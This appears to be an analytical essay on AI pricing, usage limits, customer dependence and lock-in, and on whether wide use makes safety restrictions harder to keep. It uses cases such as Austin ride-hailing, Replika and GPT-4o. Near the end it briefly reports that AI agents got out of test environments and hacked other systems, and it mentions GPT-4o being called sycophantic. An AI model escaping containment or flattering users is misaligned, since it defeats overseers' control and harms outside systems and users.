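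*Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reported that subscribers to the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans had to pay for Fable 5 by usage and received a one-time credit of $100. Even at Fable 5.2's later price, that covers only about 16 of the $6 jobs described earlier. In this case, people on small plans lost more than heavy users on large plans. Anthropic said it phased the launch because demand was unexpectedly high.

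### Adverts, cheaper models and faults

OpenAI could use adverts to end the subsidy for ChatGPT's free users without charging them. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September, according to Constantin. If a billion of them don't pay, and each still costs about $5 a year to serve, adverts would have to bring in about $5 billion a year to cover the cost.

Suppliers can also save money by moving subscribers to a model that is cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Codex rate card* says that people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account can no longer choose GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini, and directs them to the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. API customers can still use the old models. The replacement isn't evidence of lower quality, since newer models can be both better and cheaper to run, but subscribers who preferred an old model for a particular job have lost it.

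Suppliers could also save money less visibly by reducing how much a model reasons before it answers. Developers can often choose this "reasoning effort" themselves. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats the setting as part of what a customer buys, and points out that leaving it blank is also a choice, with different results for different models. If a supplier lowered the default, its price per token would stay the same, but answers to difficult questions could get worse.

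Customers can't always tell a provider's deliberate savings from faults. In November OpenAI emailed Codex users to say it had been counting too little usage for some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Gupta (2026) reported in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that subscribers reached their limits sooner after the correction, for the same fee. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because suppliers charge different amounts for several types of token and could easily get one wrong. But the email gave no figures, so customers couldn't check whether the correction only removed the error.

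### How customers cut their spending

Axios reported that Uber and the software company ServiceNow had used up their AI budgets for 2026 by mid-May. At that pace, each would have needed nearly three times its budget to cover the full year.

Spending caps are the simplest response. GitHub lets administrators set a budget for a company, a department or one employee, and stop further use once it is spent. A cap controls the bill, but it can also stop a programmer halfway through a job.

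Many companies have instead moved routine work to cheaper models. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune that companies increasingly make a mid-priced model, such as OpenAI's Terra or Anthropic's Sonnet, the default for their employees. In Ramp's data, the most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

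Even the top 1% of companies by spending in Ramp's data cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, although they still spent about $7,200 a month on each. Roytburg attributes about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue to these companies, so a small change in their spending affects the suppliers more than thousands of canceled subscriptions.

Moves to Chinese and open-weight models are harder to measure. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported in June that companies were turning to them to make their budgets last. Yet only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used such models, while on OpenRouter 77% of tokens in one July week went to models from outside the four leading American companies. Ramp counts businesses and OpenRouter counts tokens, so a few developers with very large workloads could explain much of the difference. A typical American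 business seems more likely to choose a cheaper model from its existing supplier.

### Falling token prices and rising bills

While subscribers argued about limits, Google cut the price of its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, in the same year that OpenAI and Anthropic made the API price cuts described earlier. In Ramp's data, the average price that American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September.

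OpenAI led the later part of this decline. From August 1 to early September, its average price dropped 38% to 48 cents, while Anthropic's dropped 22% to 90 cents. Kharazian told Fortune that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", since it could charge nearly twice as much as OpenAI, but that this advantage was shrinking. These averages overstate how much cheaper any particular model became, because they combine lower list prices with customers' moves to cheaper models.

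A company's bill is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the average price. Suppose a company used 1 billion tokens in March and 3 billion in September, at Ramp's average prices:

March: 1,000 million tokens × $1.15 per million = $1,150

September: 3,000 million tokens × $0.68 per million = $2,040

The bill rose by 77% even though the price fell by 41%. At the lower price, any growth in usage above about 69% would have raised the bill, and agents make it easy to increase usage by that much.

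A model with a lower price per token can cost more for the same task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks for *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, a study led from Stanford University. They compared every pair of models on each set, and in 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use.

The main cause is the text that reasoning models produce while working toward an answer, which suppliers charge for as output. An earlier version of the paper describes a competition question about a lottery, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered correctly:

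| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens used | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | 1,023 | 1.4 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3 | 12,335 | 3.7 cents |

Gemini's output price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, but Gemini used 12 times as many tokens. When Chen and colleagues left out the cost of reasoning tokens, 70% of the price reversals in that version disappeared. The cost of running agents also varies, because one model may take ten times as many steps as another to finish the same task.

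The 32% figure applies to these models and tasks, and it could be different for an ordinary company's work. *The Price of Thinking* tested each model at its full reasoning ability, whereas customers can often save money by choosing a lower setting. The paper also notes that it analyzed cost separately from quality, so a more expensive run may have produced a better answer. Even so, a company that switches models to save money should compare the cost of finished tasks. A single test isn't a safe guide to that cost, because the same model used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run of a question as on another.

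### Light and heavy users

The changes up to December 2026 have not raised prices generally. Metering and lower limits mainly affect people who run agents for hours. Most people who use a chatbot for ordinary questions pay the same as before or less, and a price war in API tokens has benefited developers and businesses.

Copilot users can see very different changes in what they pay. Suppose a quick question uses 2 cents' worth of tokens and a long coding session uses $4 worth. Two programmers on the $10 plan each ask 200 questions a month, and one also runs 20 long sessions. The one who only asks questions uses $4 of credits and still pays $10. The other uses $84, so their monthly cost rises from $10 to $84 even though GitHub hasn't raised the plan's price.

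Heavy users of ChatGPT and Claude have done better so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for the same programmers. According to Megalaa and colleagues, OpenAI won many Codex users partly by resetting their limits early, and the goodwill this earned pressured Anthropic to abandon its own cuts. These customers evidently aren't locked in, since their threats to leave helped change the companies' plans.

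The reversals also left much of the subsidy for the heaviest subscribers in place. When OpenAI dropped the cut to the $200 plan, it continued part of that subsidy, the extended limits for its always-on agents (called dots), only "for now".

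## How dependence makes safety restrictions harder to impose

OpenAI and Anthropic dropped several planned cuts to usage limits after heavy users protested. Critics fear that limits meant to prevent harm will also be dropped once enough people depend on AI. Safety restrictions on ride-hailing and chatbots have met similar resistance, and some companies and governments gave in. But subsidized access explains little of these concessions, because most of the pressure that worked came from paying customers or from the companies themselves.

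### Why wide use could block a restriction

The argument has three steps. As more people use a product, restricting it causes greater total losses. The people and companies who would bear those losses organize against the restriction. Whoever imposed it then withdraws or weakens it.

Dependence can make a restriction do more harm than good by increasing what users lose when a feature is taken away. Wide use alone doesn't have this effect, because more use usually brings more harm as well. Suppose an AI feature causes $10 of harm a year per user and is worth $8 a year to each of them. Banning it produces a net gain of $2 per user, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. If users then let their own skills fade or reorganize their work around the feature, each might lose $12 a year without it. A ban would now produce a net loss of $2 per user, because it would still prevent only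 $10 of harm.

Opponents can also defeat a ban that is still worthwhile. A thousand companies that would each lose $1 million can hire lobbyists more easily than a hundred million people who would each suffer $15 of harm, even though the second group would lose more in total.

A below-cost price brings in more users, and sooner. At first, these extra users should be the weakest opponents of a restriction. Someone who would give up a chatbot rather than pay $5 a month for it loses less than $5 a month when it disappears. Their loss grows if they build habits or a business around the low price. The heaviest subscribers are more likely to fight a restriction, since they get far more than they pay for.

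### Collingridge's dilemma

In a 1980 book, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control becomes harder because people and institutions adjust their behavior to the technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

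Below-cost pricing can make this worse by speeding up the adjustment, because some harms, such as a shortage of experienced staff after years of reduced hiring, take just as long to appear however many people use a product. But mass use exposes other problems sooner, since a million users will run into a rare fault faster than a thousand.

Collingridge also suggested remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. One is to keep several technical options open so that society doesn't rely on any single one. A hospital that has already approved a second AI supplier can cope with a ban on the first supplier's model, though it would still struggle with a ban on every supplier's models.

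*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma has been less disabling than it sounds. Governments eventually made manufacturers cut car emissions, though only after allowing millions of dirty cars onto the roads. Civil aviation became very safe because engineers built in several layers of protection. But these successes involved well-understood pollutants or a small number of competent operators. The article predicts more trouble with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits AI better than car exhaust.

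Restrictions can also fail because a technology is useful. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that these bans largely failed to stop the technology from spreading. The comparison with AI is loose, because England was protecting its industry rather than public safety. Still, the failure of the bans suggests that people will work around restrictions on a valuable technology even if no one has subsidized it.

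### When slow adoption is better

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model of how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. The technology makes each sector of the economy more productive, but there is some chance of a "disaster", meaning that it proves to have many harmful uses. Some sectors will then be unable to switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the technology when:

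extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk, so sectors should adopt gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do least damage.

In their numerical example, the chance that the technology will cause a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. Putting these numbers into the model's formula gives:

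| Year | Estimated chance of a future disaster | Share of sectors that should have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology should be adopted more slowly here because the damage grows with its capabilities, while the loss from a short delay is small compared with the benefits still to come.

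In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore the damage that falls on others. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax on using the technology. For a sector where a disaster would cause damage worth four times the sector's output, with half of that damage falling on outsiders, their formula gives a tax that starts at 71% of output and falls to 12% by year 40. If governments can't set a separate tax for each sector, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

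A below-cost price has the opposite effect of this tax, because it makes early adoption cheaper when, according to the model, it should be more expensive. It could also increase the share of sectors that get stuck, which is fixed in the model.

The 40-year figure is only an illustration. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk from AI, and they assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few people use the technology. They accept that early use might teach society how to use it safely, and that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse. The model also assumes that some sectors can't go back to the old technology after adopting the new one. It leaves out voters, lobbyists and protesting customers, so it can't show whether a government's attempt to restrict a popular product would succeed.

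### Austin: voters kept the rule and the state removed it

While Uber and Lyft were still subsidizing rides, Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint-based background checks. The companies spent millions of dollars on a campaign to overturn the rule, but on May 7, 2016, voters chose to keep it, with 56% in favor, according to Planetizen. Both companies suspended service the next morning.

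Researchers later surveyed more than 1,200 former Uber and Lyft customers about the kind of trip they had last taken with either company. The University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* (2017) reports that 42% had switched to another ride-hailing app for such trips, 41% used their own car and 3% took public transport. It also reports that 9% had bought a car. The average number of these trips fell by 64%, from 5.65 to 2.01 a month. The researchers warn that the results don't represent the whole city, but the results suggest that many riders found substitutes, though imperfect ones.

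Twelve app-based services entered the market after the companies left, and several complied with the fingerprint rule. In May 2017, the governor signed a state law that overrode Austin's. The Texas Tribune reported that the state law required annual criminal background checks but no fingerprints. More than two-thirds of the members of each chamber had supported it, and 41 other states already had comprehensive ride-hailing laws. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the day the governor signed the law.

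The stated purpose of Austin's rule was safety. The rule failed because Uber and Lyft got the state to override it. The three steps predict that riders who lost the service would force the city to retreat, but they didn't, and a majority of voters had sided with the city. Uber and Lyft also left Austin partly by choice. Lyft had quit Houston over a fingerprint rule in 2014, but Uber was operating there when the state law passed.

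Riders showed little loyalty to the companies that had complied. RideAustin, a local nonprofit, lost 55% of its trips in the first week after Uber and Lyft returned. Austin Startups' *The Austin Ride-Hail Chronicles* argues that riders wanted reliability more than low fares. In its two-week price comparison, people paid Uber and Lyft large surcharges at busy times, when the local apps charged little more than usual. Subsidized fares may have created the habit of using Uber and Lyft, but they don't seem to have brought these riders back.

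### London: the threat of a ban was enough

London's transport regulator, Transport for London, refused to renew Uber's license in September 2017. The regulator's reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes and how it obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks. Uber had 3.5 million users and 40,000 drivers in the city at the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber loses its license in London, deemed not safe enough*.

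Uber's supporters started a petition against the decision, but the regulator stood by it. In *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (Mayor of London, 2017), Sadiq Khan sympathized with drivers and customers but said "their anger really should be directed at Uber".

The law let Uber keep operating while it appealed, so nobody had to do without it. DIGIT reported that when the case reached court in June 2018, Uber's UK manager said he accepted the original refusal. By then the company had limited drivers' hours, set up 24-hour telephone support and improved its reporting of crimes, according to ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London*. The court granted a 15-month license with conditions.

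Transport for London (TfL) refused Uber a license again in November 2019. Its *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) explains that unauthorized drivers had added their photos to other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 uninsured trips. In September 2020 a court granted Uber an 18-month license with 21 requirements (JURIST's *Uber wins court challenge to continue operating in London* (2020)). TfL itself granted a 30-month license in March 2022. *How Uber Navigated Three Licensing Appeals in London and Won*, by Uber's own lawyers at Hogan Lovells, says TfL was by then praising many of the company's systems.

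London therefore made a heavily used, subsidized service safer, although the 14,000 trips show that the first round of changes wasn't enough. Uber probably valued the city too much to leave as it had left Austin, and Parliament didn't override the regulator. The case shows that a believable threat can work, but because TfL never took the service away, it doesn't show how 3.5 million users would have reacted to losing Uber overnight.

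### Replika: the restriction held only for new users

Replika is an app whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. Basic conversation is free, but erotic role play came with a subscription. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see inappropriate sexual content. The developer then removed erotic role play worldwide.

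Safety was the reason for the removal, but accounts differ on who prompted it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a response to the Italian order. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied this in an interview with Tong (*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, 2023) and said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards.

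De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023:

| Reddit posts | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% (4 posts) | 0.65% (63 posts) |

The software that sorted the posts made mistakes. When the researchers read 100 posts it had labeled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika. Reddit posters are also probably more attached to their chatbots than the average user. Even so, moderators took the reaction seriously enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

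Seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let everyone who had joined before February 1 return to the old version. It kept the restriction for newer customers, who had never had the feature. Replika therefore lifted the restriction only for people who had grown attached to the feature, which strongly supports the argument that dependence makes restrictions harder to keep.

A small group of users may have been enough to cause the reversal. Kuyda said a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), but she gave that figure only a day after announcing the option, so more may have switched later.

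Cheap access is a poor explanation for this dependence. About 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users paid $69.99 a year for features that included erotic role play. A former head of AI at the company told Tong that Replika encouraged such content once it saw that this could increase subscriptions, although Kuyda disputed that it had lured users with promises of sex. Free conversation probably started many of the relationships, but losing them was painful because of the time people had invested. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) found that users had also grieved in December 2020, when an update wiped their chatbots' history.

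The users' distress was itself a harm, so Replika also had a safety reason to soften the change. De Freitas and colleagues tested one way of doing this in a study of 320 companion app users, some of whom were asked to imagine that an update had made their chatbot cold. The average mourning score was 51 among those who could not restore the old version and 39 among those who could. An imagined loss is weaker evidence than a real one, but the result suggests that a company could reduce the harm by letting existing users keep a feature for a while. However, this would leave the feature available to the people most attached to it.

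### GPT-4o: paying customers delayed its retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that some users loved for its flattering warmth. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only subscribers got the model back.

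OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users protesting again, partly because they found the replacement cold. The company went ahead this time, so the earlier protest delayed the retirement by six months.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for the final time, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more control over warmth and personality. It didn't give safety as the reason, though critics had called the model sycophantic and removing it may have made ChatGPT safer. A company has less reason to resist users' objections when it is retiring an old product than when it believes the product is dangerous. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to developers through its API.

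The first reversal counts against the idea that subsidies create the resistance. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it only for paying users. It had more to lose by upsetting subscribers, who could cancel. A free user's protest harms a company less, unless it damages the company's reputation or advertising revenue.

Better substitutes probably made the second attempt easier. Between the two attempts, OpenAI used complaints about GPT-5 to adjust the personality of later models, and most users moved to them. A supplier that wants to withdraw a risky model could first make a safer one that people like.

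### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon fought these restrictions, wanting to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

The military relied on Claude so heavily that the government needed the six months to stop using it, even though it considered the supplier unacceptable. That reliance gave the Pentagon a strong reason to fight the limits, because it didn't want a company deciding what it could do with software it needed. Dependence also made the Pentagon's threat to leave harder to carry out. A supplier that wants to keep a safety restriction can therefore benefit from a customer's dependence, at least until the customer finds a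 replacement.

Safety was the reason for both limits. Cheap access probably did not cause the Pentagon's dependence, because the Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic in 2025 worth up to $200 million. The $1 deal better explains the health department's (HHS) reliance on Claude.

Anthropic kept its limits and was banned across the government as a result. The ban left open what the military may do with AI, because one supplier's restrictions don't bind its rivals. A company that expects its customers to leave for a less strict competitor may be less willing to keep its restrictions.

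### Limits that come before wide use

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.2 before the public had any access to lose. According to the company's November 2026 announcement, Mythos is the same model as Fable 5.2 but without Fable's strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, but organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Mythos.

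Ordinary customers have little reason to campaign for Mythos, because they never had it and Fable does most of what they want. Replika's new users were in a similar position. Early limits can still keep a useful tool from people who would have used it well, but those people are less likely to notice what they are missing.

A company can keep prices low and still restrict access. For example, it can give away the safer version of a model and check who gets the riskier one. Those checks are harder to impose if the company has already given everyone the riskier version to win customers.

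### Whether wide use also creates demand for safety

One reply to the critics is that popular products attract more regulation because more people see the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds this pattern in pollution. Supporters of controls often lose at first, but as an activity grows, they can more easily argue that its risks are large enough to regulate. In Austin, a majority voted to keep fingerprint checks even though the companies threatened to leave.

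Users and their families can also demand limits. Character.AI, another companion app, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, after parents had sued it over harm to their children. The company did this even though the service was already popular with teenagers. The lawsuits had made it expensive to do nothing, and teenagers had less power than Replika's subscribers or the Pentagon to force a reversal.

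Demand for safety is most likely to help when people can see the harm and connect it to the product. Parents can sue a company over a child's death, for example, but it is much harder to organize people around a small increase in the risk of a cyberattack or skills that fade over several years. Wide use creates both supporters and opponents of a restriction, and when the harm is hard to see or trace, the opponents will usually notice their losses first.

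The type of restriction also matters. London made Uber check its drivers properly while letting people keep using it, and few passengers would object to that. Users have much more reason to fight a rule that takes away a chatbot's personality, or the chatbot itself.

The EU can now impose either kind. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their suppliers, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission doesn't appear to have restricted any model yet. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because AI agents from both companies had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

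If the Commission follows London's example, it will threaten to exclude a model, then let it stay in exchange for safety improvements. The threat works only if the companies believe it. Both the Commission and OpenAI know that blocking ChatGPT across the EU now would disrupt far more work than Italy's ban did in 2023, which makes the threat less credible.

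## How lock-in weakens a supplier's incentive to reduce harm

A business that can't easily leave its AI supplier has less power to make the supplier careful. Burnat and Davidson built an economic model of how this could increase harm. In their numerical example, expected harm is about 75% higher with high switching costs than with none, but strong independent audits can eliminate it even if customers stay locked in. Nobody appears to have tested the model on AI suppliers, and the closest evidence from other industries is mixed.

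### The supplier, the customer and the regulator

The supplier moves first, choosing the system's auditability, t, and how much mitigation to do, e. Auditability is how easily others can check the system, for example by reading its documentation or testing it. Mitigation is work that makes harm less likely. The customer, such as a hospital, sees both choices and adopts the system only if t reaches a minimum set by purchasing rules. It then chooses its level of monitoring, m. A regulator penalizes the supplier if harm occurs and there is evidence of it.

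Chance of harm = θ − e

Chance of evidence, p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

Here θ is the chance of harm without mitigation, and α and β measure how well auditability and monitoring produce evidence. More auditability or monitoring makes evidence more likely, but with diminishing returns.

Supplier's payoff = B − costs of t and e − λF(θ − e)(p + Δ)

B is what the supplier gains from the sale, λF is the size of the penalty, and Δ is the extra exposure that independent audits create. Doubling either kind of effort quadruples its cost.

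Customer's payoff = V − I − cost of m − κ(θ − e)(1 − pδ/(1 + s))

A customer harmed by an AI can, with evidence, recover a share of the loss, perhaps by demanding compensation and threatening to leave. Burnat and Davidson call this share effective recourse and set it at δ/(1 + s), where s is the switching cost and δ is the share recovered when s is 0. If δ is 1, the customer recovers half the loss when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9.

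### From weaker threats to more harm

The customer keeps adding monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it could expect to recover:

k_m × m = κ(θ − e) × δ/(1 + s) × β exp(−αt − βm)

The constant k_m sets the cost of monitoring. A higher switching cost makes the right-hand side smaller, so the customer monitors less. For example, a hospital gains little from discovering that its AI gives bad advice if the supplier knows the hospital can't leave.

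The supplier expects this. It chooses the minimum auditability, because anything more would cost money and make a penalty more likely. Its mitigation is:

e = (λF/k_e) × [p + (1 − p) × βm/(1 + βm) + Δ]

The constant k_e sets the cost of mitigation. The first term in the brackets, p, appears because preventing harm saves the supplier more in penalties when evidence is likely. The second appears because a safer system gives the customer less reason to monitor, which also benefits the supplier by making evidence of any remaining harm less likely. Both terms shrink when the customer monitors less, so the supplier does less mitigation. If the formula gives more than θ, the supplier stops at θ, where the chance of harm is zero.

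Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the supplier meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society. Its paperwork looks the same whether switching costs are high or low, so a buyer who reads only the paperwork can't see the difference in harm.

### A worked example

Burnat and Davidson set the chance of harm without mitigation at 60%, the minimum auditability at 0.2, and every other constant at 1. With these numbers, preventing all harm is worth the cost to society. They report the cases s = 9 and s = 1, and solving their equations for s = 0 gives the case without switching costs:

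| Setting | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost grows without bound | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| s = 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| s = 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| s = 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| s = 1 with strong audit rights (Δ = 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Lock-in increases the harm, but more than half of the harm at s = 9 would remain if switching were free. Evidence emerges only about 30% of the time, so the supplier often escapes a penalty even when customers can leave at no cost.

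*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a company that checks an AI system pays the whole cost, although other companies also benefit from what it learns. Customers may therefore monitor too little even when they could easily switch suppliers.

Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Nobody has measured s for a real customer. s is probably low for most consumers and developers, who can change AI supplier easily, and higher for a large organization whose contract is about to end.

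### Four remedies

Burnat and Davidson compare four ways to increase mitigation:

| Remedy | How it works in the model | Does it work if customers stay locked in? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Outsiders find evidence without the customer's help | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Reports of harm reach the regulator | Yes |
| Liability for outcomes | The supplier pays when harm occurs, whether or not audits or monitoring detect it | Yes |
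| Portability | Customers can move their work more easily | No, because it works by reducing lock-in |

In the example, audits eliminate harm at any switching cost once Δ reaches about 0.42. Under the strong audit rights in the last row of the earlier table, Δ is more than twice that, so the lower switching cost there doesn't reduce harm any further. Weaker audits can still reduce harm more than portability does. With Δ at 0.2 and s still at 9, expected harm is 0.19, slightly less than with free switching alone.

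In Burnat and Davidson's model, audit rights, reporting and liability all reduce harm by raising the supplier's expected penalty for it. Burnat and Davidson describe audit rights as the strongest single remedy, but reporting or liability would reduce harm just as much if it raised the penalty by the same amount. The choice between the three therefore depends on how well each works in practice.

Audits work only if the auditors are independent and have enough access. Customers often ask for broad audit rights over their data, and suppliers often try to limit those rights, according to Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech Sourcing Key Considerations for Multivendor AI Solutions* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, supplier-controlled documents mainly raise t, while tests run by the regulator raise Δ.

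A case from cloud computing suggests that lock-in can also weaken auditors, an effect the model leaves out. In 2026, ProPublica reported on FedRAMP, the US government program that checks the security of cloud services. From 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft to show how a service for sensitive government data encrypted that data, and for years they considered the answers incomplete. Agencies could use the service during the review, and it spread across the government. FedRAMP approved it in late 2024, largely because so many agencies already relied on it.

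Microsoft also hired the outside firms that assessed the service. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two of them had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed. One of the firms denied this, and Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation". If ProPublica's account is right, audits should come before a product is widely used, while a regulator can still realistically reject it.

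Incident reporting could weaken in a similar way. In the model, the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form is fixed. In practice, someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it, and customers who monitor less will notice fewer. A duty to report would then work best for harms that are obvious without monitoring.

Liability for outcomes avoids this problem in theory, because the supplier pays for harm even if nobody monitored its system. Existing law falls short of this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made some AI claims easier to prove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that product liability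 is difficult to apply to the companies that supply AI models.

Portability gives customers back some power. It also leads them to spend more on monitoring, but in the example this extra cost is tiny compared with the reduction in harm. Customers can get some of the benefit of portability through their contracts. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026) describes agreements that treat AI as a critical outsourced service and include terms for moving to another supplier. Customers do better to ask for these terms before signing because, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out, the lack of alternatives later also makes it harder to negotiate.

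### Whether a subsidy creates the lock-in

The model doesn't include a price. The customer starts with a given switching cost, and no equation links that cost to a discount. Critics who use the model to argue against cheap AI therefore have to show separately that low prices lead to lock-in.

Microsoft's free security upgrades for the US government are the best-documented example of that step. In 2021 the company offered agencies its more expensive security tools free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them. The license that included these tools cost nearly 60% more than the one many agencies had. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the Defense Department, which had refused for years to pay for the upgrade, started paying when the free period ended. Former salespeople said they had expected this because removing the tools would be expensive and disruptive.

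Microsoft replied that it was responding to an urgent government request and that agencies were free to choose other suppliers. Some agencies may have stayed because they valued the tools after several serious cyberattacks. The case is good evidence that a giveaway can lead to lock-in, but it doesn't show that Microsoft then put less effort into security. Russian hackers exploited a long-standing weakness in one of its products in 2020, before the offer.

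### Lost sales and higher fees

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the supplier makes only one sale, so it can't lose future business after causing harm. Including that loss could make lock-in look worse, because locked-in customers are less likely to leave. Suppose a customer is worth $1 million in future profit. If there is a 50% chance that it leaves after a serious accident, the accident costs the supplier $500,000 in expected profit. If lock-in reduces that chance to 5%, the cost falls to $50,000, even if the customer monitors the supplier as carefully as before.

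But locked-in customers can also be more profitable, so the supplier has more to lose if they do leave. Some economists expect companies to be more careful when they have future profits to protect.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which a supplier with more bargaining power may invest more in safety. One supplier sells AI to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents. It decides how much to invest in safety before negotiating a fee with each business. Safer AI saves the businesses money, and the supplier keeps more of that saving when it has more bargaining power.

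If a safety improvement would save ten businesses $100,000 each, a supplier that can keep 30% of the savings would spend up to $300,000 on it, while one that can keep 70% would spend up to $700,000. In Tsoy's model, increasing the supplier's bargaining power never reduces total safety investment, but sometimes leaves it unchanged because the businesses do less safety work of their own when the supplier does more.

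In Tsoy's model, the supplier invests more in safety if it charges a fixed fee plus the cost of running the AI than if it adds a profit margin to every token. The margin leads customers to use less AI, so the supplier gains less from making it safer. This result doesn't support below-cost pricing, since customers still pay the full cost of running the AI.

The two models disagree mainly because Tsoy's supplier can charge more for a safer product, while Burnat and Davidson's has no price to raise. Tsoy's result is more convincing for mistakes that cost a business money, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. It is less reassuring about harm to people outside the deal, because a business won't pay extra to prevent losses it doesn't bear. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. In Tsoy's model, a business that can't reach a deal with the supplier has to do without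 the AI, so the supplier's power comes more from dependence than from lock-in.

### Do customers with fewer alternatives complain less?

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", meaning that customers leave, and "voice", meaning that they complain. He saw that customers without alternatives may complain more, because they have no other recourse, but that a company can ignore complaints from customers who can't threaten to leave.

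In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021) studied 4 million Twitter posts to or about US airlines. Passengers complained more when flights ran late, especially where the airline operated a large share of local flights. The same delays produced about 50% more complaints when the airline was dominant, according to the Rotman School of Management. Airlines were also more likely to reply to passengers in places where they were dominant.

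Gans and colleagues explain this with a model of repeated dealings. A dominant airline earns more from each passenger, so it has more reason to make amends and keep them. Passengers complain because they expect a response. Burnat and Davidson leave out this kind of long-term relationship, which could lead customers with few alternatives to produce more evidence of problems.

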